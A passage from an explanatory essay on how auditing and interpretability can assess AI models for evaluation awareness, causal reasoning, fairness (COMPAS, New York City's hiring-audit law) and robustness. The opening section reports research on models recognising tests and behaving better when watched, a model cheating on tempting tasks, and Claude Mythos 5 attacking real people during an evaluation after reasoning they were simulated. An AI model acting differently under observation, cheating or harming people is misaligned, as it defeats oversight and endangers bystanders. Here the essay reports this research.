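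Figures based on what models write can also be too low. When AISI asked Claude models after an interaction whether they had been in a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found a similar fall in OpenAI's models, with GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Given the AISI result, such a fall is weak evidence that a model recognises fewer tests.

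Evidence from inside a model can help here. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

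Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Tests would then show misbehaviour in only 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of conversations, a tenth of the real rate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on an ordinary programming task.

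Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that the task was a test had no significant effect. Telling them what the test was for had a significant effect, and the correct aim and a wrong aim shifted the results in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the line that reduced cheating also indicated what the benchmark measured. An auditor therefore can't correct for the gap by lowering every score, since a model that misunderstands a test may look worse than it is.

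Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. The incident strongly supports this recommendation, because the targets were real regardless of the model's reasoning.

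Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

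Models may also answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the research organisation Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not.

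Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no clues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't help anticipate new problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes a partial solution in which developers simulate a new model's release using real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed. The new model then has fewer clues that it is being tested, and developers can find some problems before release. However, the conversations contain only the kinds of request people made of the earlier model, so the method may miss problems that arise when people use the new one differently.

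## Can either one show that a model relies on real causes?

Asking whether a model relies on real causes can mean asking whether its inputs cause the outcome in the world, for instance whether living in a certain area makes people less likely to repay a loan. It can also mean asking what causes the model's output. A complete explanation of the model's output can leave unanswered whether the inputs cause the outcome in the world.

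Anyone with the loan model's three weights can fully explain its decisions, including that it refused the applicant because of their postcode. But they can't tell from the weights whether the area affects repayment, because training only fits the weights to past outcomes. If the applicant moved to an average area, they would get the loan, but they might be exactly as likely to default as before.

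*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that whenever two things go together, an unobserved cause of both may be responsible. It suggests only that the patterns found by interpreting a model may provide hypotheses for scientists to test. In the heart disease study described earlier, for example, a model proposed genes and laboratory experiments then confirmed most of them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

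*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which the pneumonia model mentioned earlier rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. In a readable model, the effect of asthma is separately visible, so a doctor can notice that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk without having planned to check. An examiner limited to queries would have to think of comparing patients who differ only in asthma.

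Reading the model shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but not why. The model could have learned this pattern because asthma protected the lungs, because asthma patients recognised breathing trouble sooner and came to hospital earlier, or because hospitals treated them more aggressively. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* attributes the pattern to more aggressive treatment, but choosing that explanation requires knowledge of how hospitals work.

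The link the model learned between asthma and survival may have been causal. If asthma led to more aggressive treatment and the treatment saved lives, then asthma did lower the death rate under the hospital care of the time. The relationship would last only as long as that care did. Someone could correct the asthma effect by hand, but would need medical knowledge to choose the new value. If nearly all the asthma patients on record received extra care, the records can't show how many would have died without it.

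### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions onto a ladder with three rungs. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this ladder to research on language models. The lowest rung is *association*, or whether two things go together. The second is *intervention*, or whether changing one changes the other. The third is for *counterfactual* questions, about whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different. Evidence that answers a question on one rung doesn't in general settle the question on the rung above.

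Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers in two districts:

| | Repaid in North | Repaid in South |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| No steady job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| All borrowers | 420 of 500 (84%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |

The lender doesn't record jobs, so it sees only the last row, where the district predicts repayment well. But among people with the same job status, the repayment rate is the same in each district. If a steady job makes people more likely both to live in North and to repay, and nothing else connects the two, then moving every borrower to North would leave the overall repayment rate at 75%.

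In a different town, the last row could be the same because North has better transport to work, and moving there really would raise a South borrower's chance of repaying from 66% to 84%. The two lenders' records would be identical, and even ten times as many records of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the towns. Recording borrowers' jobs would help, but a lender would do that only if it already suspected that jobs mattered. An experiment that moved randomly chosen borrowers would settle the question, but it may not be feasible.

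Even an experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose the lender sends payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers, and 80% of those borrowers repay, compared with 70% of the others. Ana received a reminder and repaid, but these results don't show whether she would have repaid without it.

- If 70% of borrowers always repay, 10% repay only with a reminder and 20% never repay, the chance is 70/80, or 87.5%.
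- If 50% always repay, 30% repay only with a reminder and 20% repay only when nobody pesters them, the chance is 50/80, or 62.5%.

Both populations would produce exactly the same experimental results. An examiner can rerun the refused applicant's file through the loan model with one number changed, but nobody can repeat what happened to Ana with one condition changed.

### Changing one part of a network

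Questions about what causes a model's output are easier in this respect, because researchers can change any part of a neural network they have access to. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the cost of computation is the only limit on such experiments, which neuroscientists can't say of brains. Activation patching is a common way to run them. Joshi and colleagues describe how it works for a language model that has to complete "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to":

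1. Run the model on this prompt, for which the right answer is "John", and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on a second prompt with the two names swapped, and save that activity too.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with that head's output from the second run. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.
4. Check whether the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary".

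Suppose the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary" is 3 on the first prompt, −3 on the second and 1 after the patch. The patch has moved the result two points of a possible six, so this head contributes partially to the answer on this prompt. Lan and colleagues warn that changing the scoring measure can reorder which parts seem important, and that an unnatural second prompt can put the network into states it never normally enters.

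A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched part is necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which a network's input is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Patching a 1 into A when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so A is sufficient. But switching A off when the input is 1 leaves the output at 1, because B still works. The same is true of B, so a researcher who tested only one part might call it "the mechanism" and miss the other.

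Setting each part separately distinguishes the explanations, whereas preferring the smallest one doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small. An explanation that leaves B out predicts that turning B on has no effect, and the experiment refutes it. Only the explanation with both parts fits the results.

### Wording that outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research often makes stronger causal claims than its evidence supports. Their main example is a model refusing a request. If a probe can predict the refusal from the model's activity, that shows an association between the two. Changing the activity to make the model refuse is an intervention, but it doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism or that the change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Joshi and colleagues want researchers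 to specify what quantity they are estimating, what they changed, and which other explanations would fit the same results.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 graded both the method behind each claim and the claim's wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims it could grade, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than their method, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The figure falls to 47% if phrases that may be just convention don't count. When seven language models graded the same claims, they agreed only moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

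The headline figure depends heavily on what "encodes" means. Most of the gaps were a single rung, typically because a paper described a patching result as showing what a part of the network "encodes" or "performs". If these words belong one rung lower, most of these gaps disappear. Placing them there is somewhat justified, because a network that always gives the same output for the same input can be rerun on that input with one part changed, which answers the narrow counterfactual about that part. The two-rung gaps, 12.4% of claims, are harder to justify. In these, a paper typically found that a probe could read some information from a network, but described the result in words that suggest the network uses that information.

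Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the wording, and shouldn't be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Such a misunderstanding is dangerous for an auditor, who could read "the network encodes ethnicity" as a finding of discrimination. If the evidence is a probe, the statement may mean only that ethnicity can be worked out from the postcode.

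### Many explanations for one network

Better wording wouldn't help if several incompatible explanations passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a series of logic gates, or about 45,500 in all.

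They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but still left more than one.

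These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. Later work suggests that the problem doesn't go away, though it disagrees about how serious it is:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the input statistics while keeping the task the same produced circuits made of different parts, but these circuits were interchangeable in what they did.
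- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and followed the effects through to a statement for a regulator. Its circuits were not interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

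The first two results are compatible, since one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis. The second is more worrying for audits, because two honest analysts could give different explanations of the same model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even swapping examples for others with the same meaning can change a circuit substantially, and proposes methods that guarantee a stable result. A stable explanation would not depend on the choice of examples, but it could still be one of many.

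Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. Similarly, if an engineer only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this is good enough. This standard is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a network uses postcodes to estimate default rates or to guess ethnicity. If both explanations pass every test, the regulator can't base a finding on either.

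### Maps that fit anything

The search that starts from an algorithm relies on a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. To test them both, the researcher uses the map to replace one variable's value in the current run with its value from a run on another input, then checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange accuracy.

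The result depends on which maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's internal activity retains all the information in the input and can produce every possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then compute the right answer and push the network towards it, so the "explanation" describes the map's computation instead of the network's.

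The researchers also found this in practice, using a task like the one with Mary and John and an algorithm that chooses a name by checking the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, at 100% interchange accuracy. Linear maps, which just form weighted sums of the network's activity, came close to a perfect match only after the model had been fully trained.

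One reply is to test the map on new cases. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, accuracy was low, and Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a central role. Geiger and colleagues also connect the matter to generalisation and prediction. They trace the difficulty to an old objection in philosophy that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system would implement almost any computation. They accept that lax rules for maps can allow too many claims about what a system represents.

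Another reply is to allow only linear maps. That avoids the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. For example, a language model might correctly choose "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, with an internal signal of −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. Somebody then adds a neuron whose value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" but which has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

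A linear map can combine the useless neuron and the number signal into one variable, with equal weight on each. When the researcher copies this variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, half the difference between the neuron's two values is added to the number signal. The signal rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "are". The test suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, but that link exists only in the map. *Parasite Features* found similar false links in real language models, in grammar and two-digit addition.

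Makelov and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023, when they warned that such interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both points can be true, but the reply won't satisfy an examiner who wants to know what actually causes the network's outputs. Such an intervention could make a lender's network appear to act on ethnicity when it encodes that information but doesn't use it. The examiner should therefore ask for tests on new kinds of input and for evidence that the supposed link operates without intervention.

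### Causal models as a remedy

A more ambitious proposal is to build causal knowledge into the model from the start. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that this can reconcile fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability with one another and with accuracy. Each property requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under some change, such as a move to another hospital for robustness, or the removal of one person's record from the training data for privacy. These requirements conflict when developers enforce them on every correlation at once. A causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, would let developers block the harmful pathways and keep the useful ones.

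They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients, some of whom return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission by three routes, one direct, one through laboratory results and one through insurance type, and the researchers count only the route through laboratory results as legitimate. Scans contain marks that differ between hospitals but don't affect readmission. The causal model uses only the laboratory results and the hospital. Of five methods, it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on a wider range of simulated hospitals, did best in a hospital that was in neither method's training data.

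The comparison favours the causal model in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. They gave it the true causal graph. The explainability score measures how much of the variation in predictions comes from the laboratory results and the hospital, so a model with no other inputs automatically gets the maximum score. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance type, so dropping that one input improved both. The other methods didn't receive the hospital as an input, and all the results come from one set of equations. The simulation shows that some of these conflicts can disappear when developers know the causes, but it doesn't show that developers can discover those causes.

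Real causes are difficult to identify. The lender with two districts could draw a graph in which living in North helps people repay, or one in which steady jobs explain the whole difference between the districts, and its records would fit both. If the first graph were right, the lender could justify keeping the postcode as a real cause. If the second were right, the postcode would be a stand-in for jobs. Neither the model's weights nor a complete log of its decisions could show which graph is right.

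A written graph at least gives an auditor something specific to challenge. The auditor can ask what evidence supports each arrow, whether anyone ran an experiment, and whether the model follows the graph the lender drew. But even a correct graph wouldn't end every dispute because, as Binkyte and colleagues accept, people may consider it unfair to base a decision on a factor that really does cause the outcome.

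## Can either one show that a model is fair?

Whether it is unfair to use a factor that actually causes the outcome depends on how fairness is defined. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and one model often can't satisfy them all. An audit can estimate how far a model departs from some of them, and reading the model can help locate the source of a gap between groups, but someone still has to choose which definition to use.

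### Five definitions

| Definition | What it requires of the lender | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each group has the same approval rate | Decisions, and each applicant's group |
| Equalised odds | People who would repay have the same approval rate in each group, and so do people who would default | Decisions, groups, and whether each person repays |
| Calibration | Of the people to whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% repay in each group, and likewise for every other figure | Predicted chances, groups and outcomes |
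| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar decisions | Decisions, and an agreed measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group | A causal model of how group membership affects people's lives |

Demographic parity is the only one of these fairness criteria that an auditor can estimate from outputs and group membership alone. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason, and notes that equalised odds also requires the true outcomes. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

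Demographic parity is the easiest definition of fairness to check, but it is also easy to satisfy with bad decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that when groups differ in how many people qualify, a decision-maker can reach parity by picking unqualified members of one group. For example, a lender could approve the most reliable half of one group and a random half of the other. Checking equalised odds would reveal this, because the lender would refuse reliable borrowers in the second group far more often.

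Individual fairness depends on which people count as similar. The refused applicant would have got the loan with an average postcode. This shows that the lender treated similar people differently only if area is irrelevant, so that two applicants who differ only in postcode count as similar.

Testing for counterfactual fairness requires more than changing the ethnicity recorded on an applicant's form. The loan model has no input for ethnicity, so that change never affects the score. But suppose landlords in the town have long steered minority families into certain areas. If the refused applicant had belonged to the majority, they might have lived in an area with an index of 0.5, which would give a score of 2 and an approval. The 0.5 comes from a theory about the town, and examining the model's weights or outputs cannot confirm it.

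### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts have used it in decisions about pre-trial release, probation and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores with later records from Broward County in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that similar shares of high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended.

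ProPublica compared *false positive rates*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal across groups. Northpointe compared *precision*, the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is a yes-or-no version of calibration. Both could be right because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

Suppose a tool has the same precision and misses the same share of reoffenders in two groups:

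| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 600 (50%) | 300 (25%) |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 480 | 240 |
| Reoffenders it misses | 120 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| Other people it flags | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 480 of 640 (75%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |
| False positive rate | 160 of 600 (27%) | 80 of 900 (9%) |

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and PPV its precision. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N*. For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

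FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and miss rates are equal, only the first factor differs between the groups. It is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is three times as high. The false positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or it catches no reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity to analyse the COMPAS dispute in 2017.

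Developers can equalise the false positive rates, but the groups will then differ in precision or in the share of reoffenders the tool misses. To lower group A's false positive rate to 9% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 73% of that group's reoffenders. If it still missed only 20%, its precision in group A would have to rise to 90%, and a flag would then mean a 90% chance of reoffending in group A but 75% in the other group.

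An auditor can measure all of these rates but can't remove the conflict between them. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge who relies on a flag needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. The base rates are also open to challenge, because records include only the offences that the authorities know about. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be higher even if its behaviour is the same.

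### What reading the model leaves open

Developers often try to make a model fair by leaving out the protected attribute, such as ethnicity or sex. This doesn't work if proxies for it remain. Daish and colleagues note that researchers predicted the problem as early as 1991.

Suppose North and South each have 1,000 applicants, and 200 in North and 800 in South belong to an ethnic minority. The lender's model approves 60% of applicants in North and 40% in South, whatever their ethnicity. It approves 120 + 320 = 440 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 560 of the 1,000 others, a gap of 12 percentage points, although it never received anyone's ethnicity.

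Nobody could find this gap by reading the weights, because the weights don't show who lives where. Removing the postcode might not close it, since income or type of job may also differ between the groups. Leaving out a protected attribute can even make a score less fair by one of the definitions. If women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk, so it won't be calibrated for them.

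Reading a model is more useful once someone has found a gap between groups. In a weighted sum, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each weight times the gap in that input's average. Suppose minority applicants average 0.6 lower on the postcode index and 0.2 lower on income, and have the same average debt. Their average score is then 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 points lower. The postcode accounts for 1.2 of those points, so the lender can investigate it first.

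Daish and colleagues describe a similar calculation for opaque models. The auditor shuffles one input among the applicants, runs the model again and measures how much the gap shrinks. If shuffling postcodes reduces the gap from 12 points to three, the postcode accounts for nine of those points. The auditor only needs to query the model, so even finding a gap's source doesn't always require looking inside it.

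However, knowing that the postcode causes the gap doesn't establish whether the lender may use it. That depends on what the law allows, whether a less harmful input would predict repayment equally well, and whether the area affects repayment, which the lender's records may not show.

### Do explanations help people notice discrimination?

Many researchers expect explanations to make decisions fairer. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) says that interpretable models help people identify and address biases. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and found seven typical claims of this kind. They concluded that many were vague, had no clear ethical basis or didn't match what explanation methods can do. They ask researchers to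 specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, who benefits and how.

People often confuse making a decision fairer with making it feel fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it. A lender that discriminates could therefore make its decisions feel fairer by explaining them better in its letters, while discriminating as much as before.

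In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Navita Goyal and colleagues compared models that used a protected attribute directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the indirect one, and in both cases they tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias, or about the proxy's link to the protected attribute, helped them recognise the indirect bias and make fairer decisions. In the loan case, an explanation of the model is unlikely to reveal the link between postcodes and ethnicity, because that link is a fact about the town.

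Daish and colleagues tested a more direct approach by showing people a chart of how biased the AI was. They asked 48 Americans without expert training to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the profiles so that criminal history and reoffending no longer depended on race or sex. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

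The average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 19 with the AI and 14 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced bias. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

The unequal numbers of decisions seriously weaken this conclusion. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction, so random variation, which is greater in small samples, counts as bias. With four Black and four white candidates, changing a single decision moves one group's denial rate by 25 points. An unbiased person who tossed a coin for every decision would have an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is almost identical to the measured gaps. They ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect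 from the unequal numbers, but the coin-toss figures suggest that the whole improvement could be due to chance. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

### Measuring gaps in small groups

A statistical fairness audit compares rates between groups, so it doesn't depend on what people notice. Its weak point is the data. In the experiments described earlier, Goyal, Cen and Ho found that more queries improved estimates of a fairness gap more than access to a model's internals did.

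An audit needs an especially large sample to measure gaps for small groups. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and approves about half of them, and the auditor compares a minority with a majority group of 5,000. If the minority has 200 applicants, the 95% margin of error on the gap in approval rates is about seven percentage points. For the 100 women among them, it is about ten points. If 33 of these women are over 50, the margin for that group is about 17 points, so even a 15-point gap could be due to chance.

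Auditors who compare only large groups can miss differences between the smaller groups within them. If a lender approves 30% of minority women, 70% of minority men, 70% of majority women and 30% of majority men, and the four groups are the same size, then the approval rate is 50% for women, men, the minority and the majority. An auditor would find the differences only by looking at sex and minority status together.

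Choosing queries carefully can reduce the number an audit needs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how well a model ranked comments about one group and how well it ranked comments about another. A good ranking puts toxic comments above harmless ones. Their method trains two stand-in models that match the real model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the real model about the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

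For a deliberately biased classifier, the method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 when sampling evenly across the groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model tested on guessing people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The reduction was smaller when a rougher estimate was enough. The auditor also needs a pool of texts, about 50,000 in these tests, for which the groups and correct answers are known. The method therefore reduces the number of queries but not the work of labelling, which may be the harder part if nobody recorded people's ethnicity.

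Several auditors could pool their data, as Biswas and colleagues propose. A hospital or employer alone may have too few cases, or too unusual a mix of them, to get a reliable estimate. In one test with 20 auditors whose data differed greatly, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale 2 wide. If auditors add up their counts for each group instead of averaging their estimates, they get the same answer as one auditor with all the data, without sharing anyone's records.

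But a dishonest auditor can send false counts. In a simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make an unfair model appear fair. Biswas and colleagues limit how much each auditor can contribute per round and give less weight to auditors whose reports don't match their own earlier ones. With this defence, no clearly unfair model passed even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Dishonest auditors could still easily change the verdict on nearly fair models.

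The company under audit may also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently. Biswas and colleagues assume this can't happen because their queries look like ordinary use. A safer check is to compare the answers with decisions real applicants received.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried statistical fairness audits on a large scale. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results and notify candidates.

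The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. This barely meets ISO's definition of an audit, because there is no standard of fairness for the tool to meet. The ratio also measures only demographic parity, not whether the tool picks the people who would do the job well.

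Few employers have published audit reports or notices. Researchers for *Null Compliance* spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website. Among 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. It is impossible to say how many of the others broke the law, because a missing audit could also mean that the law didn't apply. The researchers call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether that is the case.

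In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, but both results can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

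The bigger problem was that 83% of the audits had applicants whose sex or ethnicity was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

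The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and this often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may contain few or none of its own decisions. Some audits used invented test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could have the same share above the median but very different chances of an interview.

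Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) testified that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set.

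Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP refused to search for violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

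The agency has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Tougher enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but Local Law 144 would still allow them to use a tool no matter how low its impact ratios were.

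## Can either one show that a model is robust?

A robust model keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or its surroundings change. People use the word for at least three kinds of change, and a model can cope with one kind and fail badly on another:

- *Small deliberate changes.* Someone alters an input slightly to get a different answer. A fraudster might change a few pixels in a scanned payslip. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.
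- *Shifts in the data.* The inputs are of the same type as before but come in different proportions or with different patterns, such as more self-employed applicants, or X-rays from another hospital's scanner.
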